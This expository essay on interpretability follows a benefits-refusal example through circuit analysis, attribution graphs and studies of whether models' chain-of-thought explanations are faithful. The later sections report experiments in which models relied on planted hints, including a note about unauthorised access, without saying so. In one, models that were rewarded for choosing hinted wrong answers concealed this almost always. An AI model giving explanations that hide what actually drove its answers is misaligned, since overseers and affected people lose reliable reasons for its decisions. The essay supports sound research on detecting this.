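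The three connections form a chain from the input through a feed-forward network and an attention head to the output. If they mattered only as parts of that chain, cutting one would do as much damage as cutting two. Cutting two does more, so each connection must also carry information along other routes, and a diagram of the chain alone would be misleading.

### Causes that interact

Two causes can also depend on each other. Suppose the claimant's paperwork is incomplete and the probability of refusal varies as follows:

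| | Appointment kept | Appointment missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork complete | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Paperwork incomplete | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The missed appointment adds 0.35 if the paperwork is incomplete but only 0.05 if it is complete. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the refusal was due to the missed appointment, although Shapley-style scores will give one by averaging over the two situations. An accurate explanation would have to describe how the two facts interact. That is manageable for two facts, but a file may contain hundreds, and the model can combine them in many ways.

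### Finding variables that people understand

So far the variables have had convenient names, such as "the appointment pathway". A network's own units, called neurons, don't come with names.

Labelling the neurons doesn't solve the problem because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe as squeezing many features into a limited number of dimensions. The model spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts, so "missed appointment" is unlikely to have a neuron to itself. A researcher can train a simple classifier, or probe, to detect the missed appointment from the activations as a whole. But as Sawant and Krejčí point out, detecting information in the activations doesn't explain how the model uses it, or whether it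 uses it at all.

Researchers therefore train separate networks to break activations down into "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts, though these may be narrower than the ones people would choose. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Larger sets of features tended to contain even more specific ones.

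People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They could correct this because arithmetic let them test every combination. They expected the problem to be worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features". A feature labeled "missed appointment" could respond to any sign of an uncooperative claimant, and someone reading the label would not know.

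### Activation patching

Activation patching is the basic experiment for testing a component's causal role. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on the original input, in which the researcher saves all the activations.
2. A corrupt run on a version that lacks the information of interest.
3. A patch run, in which the researcher swaps one component's activations between the first two runs and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally.

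In the benefits example, the clean file records the missed appointment and gives a refusal probability of 0.82. The corrupt file records a kept appointment and gives 0.47. Suppose copying one attention head's activations from the corrupt run into the clean run lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.60. That head then accounts for 0.22 of the 0.35 gap, or 63%.

Noising, which copies corrupt activations into a clean run, tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupt run, tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two pathways is enough for refusal and the corrupt run activates neither, noising one pathway has no effect, while denoising one restores the refusal. If refusal needs both pathways, noising one removes the refusal, while denoising one has no effect. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a whole class of causes.

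Patching also puts the network in states that no input would produce. After the swap, one head carries information about a kept appointment while the others carry information about a missed one. Setting a component to zero can be just as unnatural, and the choice between the two methods affects the results. Chen and colleagues used ACDC, a program that removes connections with little measured effect, to find which parts of GPT-2 handle the Mary-and-John task. At the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections when they replaced the removed activations with ones from another input, and 2,195 when they used zeros.

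An intervention might even create the pathway it seems to reveal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions can activate "dormant pathways", which play no part in the model's normal operation, and so produce explanations that misrepresent the model. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still helps people predict and control the model. Both points can be true, but a component that works as a switch helps to explain the refusal of this claim only if the component was active when the claim was refused.

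### Matching the network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction connects these experiments to a description that people can read. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a mapping from groups of activations to its variables. The mapping is consistent if translating the network's state and then applying the algorithm gives the same result as letting the network compute and translating afterwards. If $h$ stands for the activations and $\tau$ for the mapping, then

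$$\text{Algorithm}(\tau(h)) = \tau(\text{Network}(h))$$

In the benefits example, the algorithm might have two intermediate variables, "missed an appointment" and "fails the income rule", and refuse if either is true. The researcher takes one file on which both are false and another on which only "missed an appointment" is true. If the algorithm processes the first file but takes the value of "missed an appointment" from the second, its output changes from approval to refusal. The researcher then runs the network on the first file, replaces the activations that the mapping assigns to that variable with those from the second file, and checks whether the recommendation also changes to refusal.

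Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the algorithm and the network agree across many such swaps. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. This test is more demanding than predicting outputs because it also checks intermediate steps. But Méloux and colleagues note that it does not fully implement the theory behind it, which requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's lower-level states. In practice, researchers test the parts they have mapped and may leave out the rest.

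### Many explanations for one small network

A good score would be more reassuring if only one explanation could achieve it, a property called identifiability. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR through different intermediate steps. It can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", then accept either.

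Méloux and colleagues searched the network for circuits, which are parts that reproduce its behaviour by themselves, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, or about 45,500 interpretations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

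Most of these explanations are incompatible, since they propose different intermediate steps or locate the same steps in different places. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

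Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are tiny and the tasks artificial. Large language models might have fewer alternative explanations because their neurons are also used for many other tasks, but the available results from real language models don't support this idea.

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits in GPT-2 using a search that penalised reusing connections it had already found. On the Mary-and-John task, two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, each achieved 100% accuracy with everything else set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits. This overlap is very small, though about double the 46 connections that two random selections of the same sizes would share.

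### Whether several circuits mean several mechanisms

Different circuits might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must produce "D". They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They kept the task the same but varied the tokens, drawing them from four bands based on how common they were in the training data, plus a control sample. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

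The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. One might conclude that the models copy common and rare tokens by different mechanisms, but further tests did not support this:

- Connections found only with one frequency band also helped on the others.
- In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
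- The internal representations were interchangeable between bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences come mostly from the discovery program. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the input can determine which ones the program removes.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly identified two mechanisms in these models. The evidence is therefore fairly good for this copying task, though the tests could miss very small differences and do not cover features inside a component.

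Chen and colleagues conclude, more radically, that GPT-2 has several distinct mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation. Their evidence is closer to Bayat Makou and colleagues' than it may seem. Across 20 circuits for the Mary-and-John task, only 11 connections appeared in every one, but those 11 achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves, which looks like a shared core. Chen and colleagues argue that no part of this core is indispensable, because when they split the task by the order of the names in the sentence, they found accurate circuits for each version that avoided the three most important core connections.

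A causal explanation is hard to establish without agreement on what makes two mechanisms the same. Two circuits that pass the same information through different attention heads could reasonably count as one mechanism, but that is harder to argue for two circuits that compute XOR by different intermediate steps.

An explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

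When several explanations of a refused claim pass the same tests, how far the claimant can rely on them depends on what they have in common. If every circuit that passes includes a pathway from the missed appointment, she can rely on that part, whichever circuit is right. But the model might treat the missed appointment as a breach of a rule in one explanation, and infer from it that she is dishonest in another. Both explanations predict refusal, but she would contest them in different ways.

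### How attribution graphs are built

Most work on circuits looks for the parts of a network responsible for a whole task. An attribution graph instead describes how a model produced one particular token, which is closer to what a claimant would want. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward networks, using features of which few are active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
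2. They run the original model on a prompt and substitute these features for its feed-forward networks. They freeze the attention weights and some internal scaling factors at their values from this run, and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
4. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
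5. They label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
6. They test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

Freezing the attention weights makes the contributions simple to calculate. If an earlier feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a later feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of the contributions it receives. Suppose a "recommend refusal" feature receives 2.0 from a "missed appointment" feature, 1.2 from an "income above limit" feature and −0.7 from a "medical evidence" feature. Its input is then 2.5, and the graph shows where all of it came from.

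Because of the error nodes, this modified model gives the same output as the original on the prompt. That doesn't prove that it works the same way, since it could respond differently to a change in a feature, so the final step is still necessary. The features are also much less accurate without the corrections. In a small 18-layer research model, the version without error nodes or frozen attention chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts.

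### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model produced "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

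The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is an intervention, in Woodward's sense, on an intermediate step, and the result is hard to explain unless the model used something like the concept of a state. But the graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model also used the shortcut.

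Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

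These experiments reveal steps that were not apparent from the output. They also suggest that the two-pathway example is realistic. Lindsey and colleagues found that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception", with several pathways contributing to the answer on almost every prompt, sometimes competing with one another.

### Why most prompts stayed unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. The published cases are their successes, and even in these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

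Ameisen and colleagues trace many of the failures to the frozen attention weights. A graph shows what information moved between positions in the text but not why the model attended to those positions. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits why the model attended to that word, which is presumably that it followed the previous "Aunt".

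The same problem arises when a model picks from a list. In one example, the model is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active after the letter of the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph for an assistant that has to choose between "refuse" and "approve" could likewise fail to explain the choice. The claimant would want to know why the assistant gave weight to the appointment note and not, say, to a doctor's letter, and that may well depend on attention.

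Some explanations end at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its origin. The features probably represented the prompt badly because it was unlike most text. A benefits file full of form codes and abbreviations might cause a similar problem.

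A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, one has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph shows only active features by default. Researchers can find the inactive features by comparing two similar prompts, if they have some idea of what to compare.

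Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which someone has to interpret by hand. Each graph explains only one token. If the assistant writes a paragraph in support of its recommendation, a full account would need a graph for every token in that paragraph.

The graph may also describe the substitute features more accurately than it describes the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changing a feature in the modified model and in the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The substitute features can also merge a series of steps into one. On a prompt about Copenhagen, an alternative method that treated each layer separately showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the standard graph did not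 show. If the original model works that way, the standard graph is unfaithful on that point, even though it is easier to read.

For these reasons, the absence of something from a graph is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues make this point about safety audits, where failing to find a problem should only slightly reduce the suspicion that there is one. Similarly, a graph with no "missed appointment" feature would not prove that the assistant ignored the note.

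### Tracing attention

Later work has tried to explain the attention weights too. An attention head compares a description of the current position (the query) with a description of each position it could read (the key), and gives more weight where they match. If features can describe both positions, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f \, b_g \, m_{fg}$$

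where $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$ at the current position, $b_g$ is the activation of feature $g$ at the other position, and $m_{fg}$ measures how well the head matches the two. In the example about Aunt Sally, an important pair would be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt".

This takes a lot of work because there are so many feature pairs. Ameisen and colleagues' largest set of features for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active per token, which gives up to about 55,000 pairs for one attention head and two positions. Ameisen and colleagues also suspected that models spread some attention behaviour over several heads, in which case studying heads separately could mislead.

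*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025), published four months after the original graphs, explains attention patterns through such pairs and adds them to the graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small number of directions along which queries and keys match, so that a person can interpret those rather than thousands of pairs. It tests the method in a simplified setting before applying it to large language models.

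Outside researchers have also taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for studying models, describes a collaboration in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations replicated and extended the graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that a team at Fudan University has since built "Complete Replacement Models", which replace attention, as well as the feed-forward networks, with interpretable features. By 2026, anyone could generate such graphs on the site for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

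The estimate of a quarter therefore applies to an early method that took attention as given, used on a model from October 2024. The newer methods address the gap that matters most for the benefits example, since they could show why the model attended to the appointment note in a long file. But Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model by current standards, and explaining attention does not remove the error nodes or reduce several competing explanations to one.

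## What explanations in words can show

A sentence such as "the missed appointment counted against her" is much easier to use than an attribution graph, if it is true. Researchers can get such sentences by asking the model for a self-explanation, or by training a second model to read and describe the first one's activations.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

Researchers call reasoning text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. The software feeds this text back to the model, so the answer can depend on it. If $x$ is the input, $c$ the chain of thought, $y$ the answer and $e$ an explanation written afterwards, the two orders are

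$$x \to c, \qquad (x, c) \to y$$

$$x \to y, \qquad (x, y) \to e$$

When a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation can't have influenced that answer. It may still be accurate, as a witness can describe an accident without having caused it.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. Text has "causal faithfulness" if the answer depends on it, and "explanatory faithfulness" if it reflects how the model decided. A chain of thought can have the first without the second. Suppose the benefits assistant writes three paragraphs about the claimant's income, and these lead it to recommend refusal, but it took a harsh view of her income only because she had missed an appointment. The recommendation depends on the paragraphs, but they don't mention the missed appointment.

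Some products hide the chain of thought or show only a summary of it, and add a short justification that the model wrote later. A caseworker may not know which kind of text is on the screen.

### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, denies that either kind of text is an explanation. His argument goes roughly as follows:

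1. An explanation is the output of another run of the model, like any other text it writes.
2. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on facts about how the answer came about, such as the training data, weights or activations involved.
3. The model has no access to these facts while it writes the explanation.
4. The explanation therefore cannot reflect them, accurately or otherwise.

He adds that asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt may improve the answer but doesn't connect the reasons to the mechanism. He calls the resulting text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

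One example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which generated a reply that the cases were real and available in legal databases. The same process produced the cases and the assurance, so the assurance was very weak evidence that the cases existed.

Premise 1 is correct, but premise 3 is doubtful for a transformer. Attention reads only the current and earlier positions, so later text does not change the activations at the appointment note. If the conversation still contains the same text when the assistant explains its refusal, the assistant can read essentially the same activations as when it refused, which the software has either stored or recomputed. Much of the information that Sarkar says is missing is therefore available to the model, though this does not show that the model uses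 it. If the software has since deleted the chain of thought, some of that information is gone.

Premise 2 is also too strong. "The missed appointment made refusal more likely" is a causal claim that can be true without mentioning activations. A model could even infer it correctly from general knowledge of how such systems treat such files. A faithful explanation only has to be accurate, so this one would qualify, although Sarkar would be right to reply that a lucky or well-informed guess has no grounding in the mechanism. His argument does establish that a self-explanation has no special authority just because the model wrote it, and that someone has to check it from outside.

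### The dispute over privileged access

Whether models use the information available to them is an empirical question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model, with suitable prompting or training, has an advantage in interpreting itself because it can draw on internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. In prediction tests, models' own explanations did slightly better than other models' explanations, which is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

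*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports training several models to describe their own internal workings and those of other models. On all three types of explanation studied, models explained their own computations better than other models explained them. The models often lacked this ability before the training. They also did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining, so part of the advantage may come from similarity, which a closely related model would also have.

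*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a result that is harder to attribute to imitation. Training a model on explanations of its own behaviour can change that behaviour, so the explanations gradually become out of date. The trained model still described its new behaviour better than the old explanations did, without having been trained on the change.

There is also evidence that apparent introspection can have a simple source. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to begin its replies to 500 questions with words assigned at random from a list of 50, then asked it what its first word would be. The model learned to predict the word correctly, although its training had included no questions of this kind. The proposed explanation is that it had learned to associate each prompt with a word and the new question triggered the same association, so it could apparently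 make correct predictions about itself without examining anything.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a 2026 study of sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

These results show that Sarkar's claim of impossibility is too strong, but they are far from showing that models can generally report the causes of their outputs. Most of the positive evidence comes from specially trained models. Predicting an output is also easier than explaining it, since a model can predict its own answer by computing it again. For example, the benefits assistant could correctly predict that it would refuse a file and still be wrong about why.

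### How often models mention a hint

One way to test a model's explanation of its own answer is to introduce something that influences the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied this test to two models that write a chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The experimenters asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A, or invented metadata that contained an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the correct answer. After checking that the models were using the hints, the experimenters counted how often the chain of thought said so.

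Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access message, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. In one example, the question was what increases the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish instead of obesity. The model argued at length for fish and never mentioned the hint.

Anthropic then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, hoping that if the model relied more on its reasoning, its explanations would describe that reasoning better. Mentions of hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Another experiment rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their explanations mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

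The design is strong because the experimenters know what caused the answer, but it is also artificial, as Anthropic acknowledges. The questions were multiple-choice, tasks don't normally include hints, and the models could often answer without writing any reasoning. On harder problems, a model might be unable to reach its answer without revealing how. The appointment note also differs from a hint because it doesn't name an answer. The two models date from early 2025, and later models vary widely in how often they follow hints and mention them, so these figures are not current rates.

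These figures also depend on what one counts. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also from 2025, reports 59% for DeepSeek R1 when the cue is a Stanford professor's opinion, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) examines the reasoning and the answer separately, and finds keywords acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. Keyword counts can overstate faithfulness, since a model can mention a hint without relying on it. But the gap suggests that a caseworker who sees only the answer may miss something the model wrote in its reasoning.

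### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many components, so a short explanation has to leave most of it out, but what it includes might still be accurate.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, with hints from a professor, in metadata, or in the form of black squares beside the suggested answer. By the hint test, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the same chains:

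- They replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had mattered. This was true of more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and of 60% in one.
- They trained the model to forget one reasoning step and asked it to answer without a chain of thought. If the answer changed, the step counted as faithful, and one such step was enough for the whole chain. For one of the models, at least half of the chains that they could test in this way passed, whatever the task or hint.

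Both tests show that the content of the chain was connected to the answer, but not that the chain explains why the model chose the hinted answer. A step can state a fact that the model needed even when the hint determined which facts it looked for. Requiring only one step to pass is also lenient.

The separate language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable on individual chains. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors largely cancel in the total. If the judge reports mentions in 20% of chains, the true share would be about $20\% \times 0.36 / 0.31$, or 23%, assuming the error rates are the same everywhere. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two tests on chains that contained no hint words, and their findings did not change.

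### More attempts and the direct and indirect effect

If a chain of thought omits the hint only because it is compressed, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts mentions the hint. With $n$ chains that reach the hinted answer, of which $m$ mention the hint, this is the average over questions of

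$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

One model reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts with the professor hint, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference with the other two kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rising curve as a sign of incompleteness and the flat curves as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

This inference seems weak. If a model mentions the hint at random in 10% of its attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. A model that almost never mentions it will have a nearly flat curve. The curves could therefore reflect only different rates of mention. They also don't help someone who reads a single explanation, since the first model would still omit the hint nine times out of ten. Taking more attempts doesn't give the model more room in any one of them, either.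 Anthropic found that the chains that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space is an unlikely reason for the omissions, at least for the models it tested.

Their causal mediation analysis is more convincing. It asks how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain of thought, even when the chain never mentions the hint. In the benefits example, the experimenter would take one file that records a kept appointment and one that records a missed appointment, let the assistant write its reasoning for each, and then swap the reasoning. Suppose that neither text mentions appointments and the refusal probabilities are:

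| | Reasoning written for the "kept" file | Reasoning written for the "missed" file |
|---|---|---|
| File records a kept appointment | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| File records a missed appointment | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The direct effect comes from changing the file while the reasoning stays the same, and the indirect effect from changing the reasoning while the file stays the same. If $p(x, c)$ is the refusal probability, $x$ and $c$ belong to the "kept" file, and $x'$ and $c'$ belong to the "missed" file, then

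$$\text{direct} = p(x', c) - p(x, c) = 0.08$$

$$\text{indirect} = p(x, c') - p(x, c) = 0.25$$

Most of the total effect of 0.35 passes through the reasoning, and 0.02 of it arises only when both change. The text about the claimant's income therefore affected the decision, but it had become harsher because of something it never mentions.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero in all three small models. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which give the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. They also found indirect effects in two larger models, though in one the reasoning sometimes made the hinted answer less likely. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that its models seldom used their unfaithful chains of thought to reach their answers. The models and questions differed,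 so both findings may be correct.

*Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might produce an obviously illogical step or a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, and that it might act early or late in the reasoning. To tell these possibilities apart, one can cut the reasoning off at different points, let the model continue many times from each, and see where the answers begin to shift.

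Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint from the chain of thought does not prove that the reasoning was invented after the fact. But their analysis gives less support to the chain of thought as an explanation. If experimenters add one fact and the answer changes, that fact is the reason the model gave this answer rather than the other. A claimant who asks why she was refused wants that reason, so an account that discusses her income but omits the added fact leaves out what she asked for. Their result is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the reasoning text affects the answer.

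### Training models to report what influenced them

If models rarely report the causes of their outputs unprompted, developers might train them to do so. But nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on, and an explanation that is faithful for one model may be false for another. Recent methods therefore derive the training signal from the model's own behaviour.

Cheah and colleagues insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the answer changes. In their example, a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model explains this as helpfulness. When the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might decide that he wanted to take the credit. Let $I$ equal 1 if the insertion changed the answer and $M$ equal 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The training rewards the model when the two agree:

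$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Half of the training examples contain an insertion that made no difference, so the model gains nothing by mentioning every insertion or mentioning none.

Training two 8-billion-parameter models raised the correlation between influence ($I$) and mention ($M$). When the insertions were opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.664 for one model and 0.607 for the other. For single inserted words, it rose to 0.536 and 0.404. If a model mentions the insertion half of the time, a correlation of 0.664 means that mention and influence agree in about 83% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

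The gains carried over to question sets that the models had not seen in training, with correlations of up to 0.691, but hardly to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, one model reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions and the other showed no such transfer. Training on opinions did not help with inserted words. This is a serious limit for the benefits office, because an assistant that has learned to disclose the influence of a teacher's opinion may not disclose the influence of a missed appointment, and the office can't list in advance every irrelevant fact that might sway the assistant.

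The training also used labels from the original model, but training changed the model, so an insertion that once changed its answer might no longer do so. Cheah and colleagues warn that the model's decisions could have drifted towards the old labels, so part of the measured gain could come from decisions changing to fit the explanations.

A simpler form of training shows that detecting an influence and disclosing it are different skills. Models learned to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer, but in their ordinary explanations they still often wrote that the word had not affected their decision.

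In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) removed each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name that word. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the word would be "hate". They counted an explanation as faithful if masking the named word changed the model's answer. On a set of short social media posts, training raised the faithfulness score from 0.140 to 0.255 for the larger of their two models. The explanations in the training examples scored only 0.304, since removing one word often doesn't change the answer.

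They also trained models to give other forms of explanation, rewriting the sentence with the word masked or with a replacement that would reverse the answer. The improvement carried over from one form to another, but it carried over reliably to new tasks only when the model listed words. Even then, the gains were just 0.072 on a test of logical inference and 0.044 on news topics.

Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 82% to 60% after it was trained to list words. If a model's answers are less settled, removing a word may also change them more easily, which would raise the faithfulness score without improving the explanations.

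Models may not need training to explain their outputs more faithfully. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) uses an attribution method to find the words that mattered to the output, then adjusts the model's attention towards them while it writes its explanation. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf report significant gains in faithfulness on several models, but the explanation would inherit any mistakes the attribution method makes.

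### Having a second model read the activations

A second model could in principle report an influence that the first one leaves out. Researchers take activations from the model under study (the target) and insert them into another language model (the verbalizer) where it would normally receive a word. An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. One could give it the assistant's activations on the benefits file and ask how the assistant interpreted the appointment note.

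Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and for most of what goes on inside a model nobody knows the answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. If the text lets the reconstructor get close to the original numbers, it must contain much of the information in them. The procedure is as follows:

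1. Take a large collection of text, run the target model on it, and record the activations at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Start the verbalizer and the reconstructor as copies of the target.
3. Have another model summarise each passage. Train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
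4. Let the verbalizer write its own descriptions. Reward it for those that lead to accurate reconstructions, and train the reconstructor on them at the same time.

If $h$ is an activation, $z$ the verbalizer's description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

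$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The summaries in step 3 bring it to between 0.3 and 0.4, and full training to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore leave 20–40% of the variation unexplained, and whatever decided a particular output could be in that part.

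This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text stays readable because of the summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from them. The two models could still have developed a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

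### Tests by steering, and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of the couplet about the rabbit that earlier work had studied with attribution graphs. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words such as "carrot", which became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

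$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

and added a scaled copy of it to the model's activations at the line break. This worked about half the time, with new lines that ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the others were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

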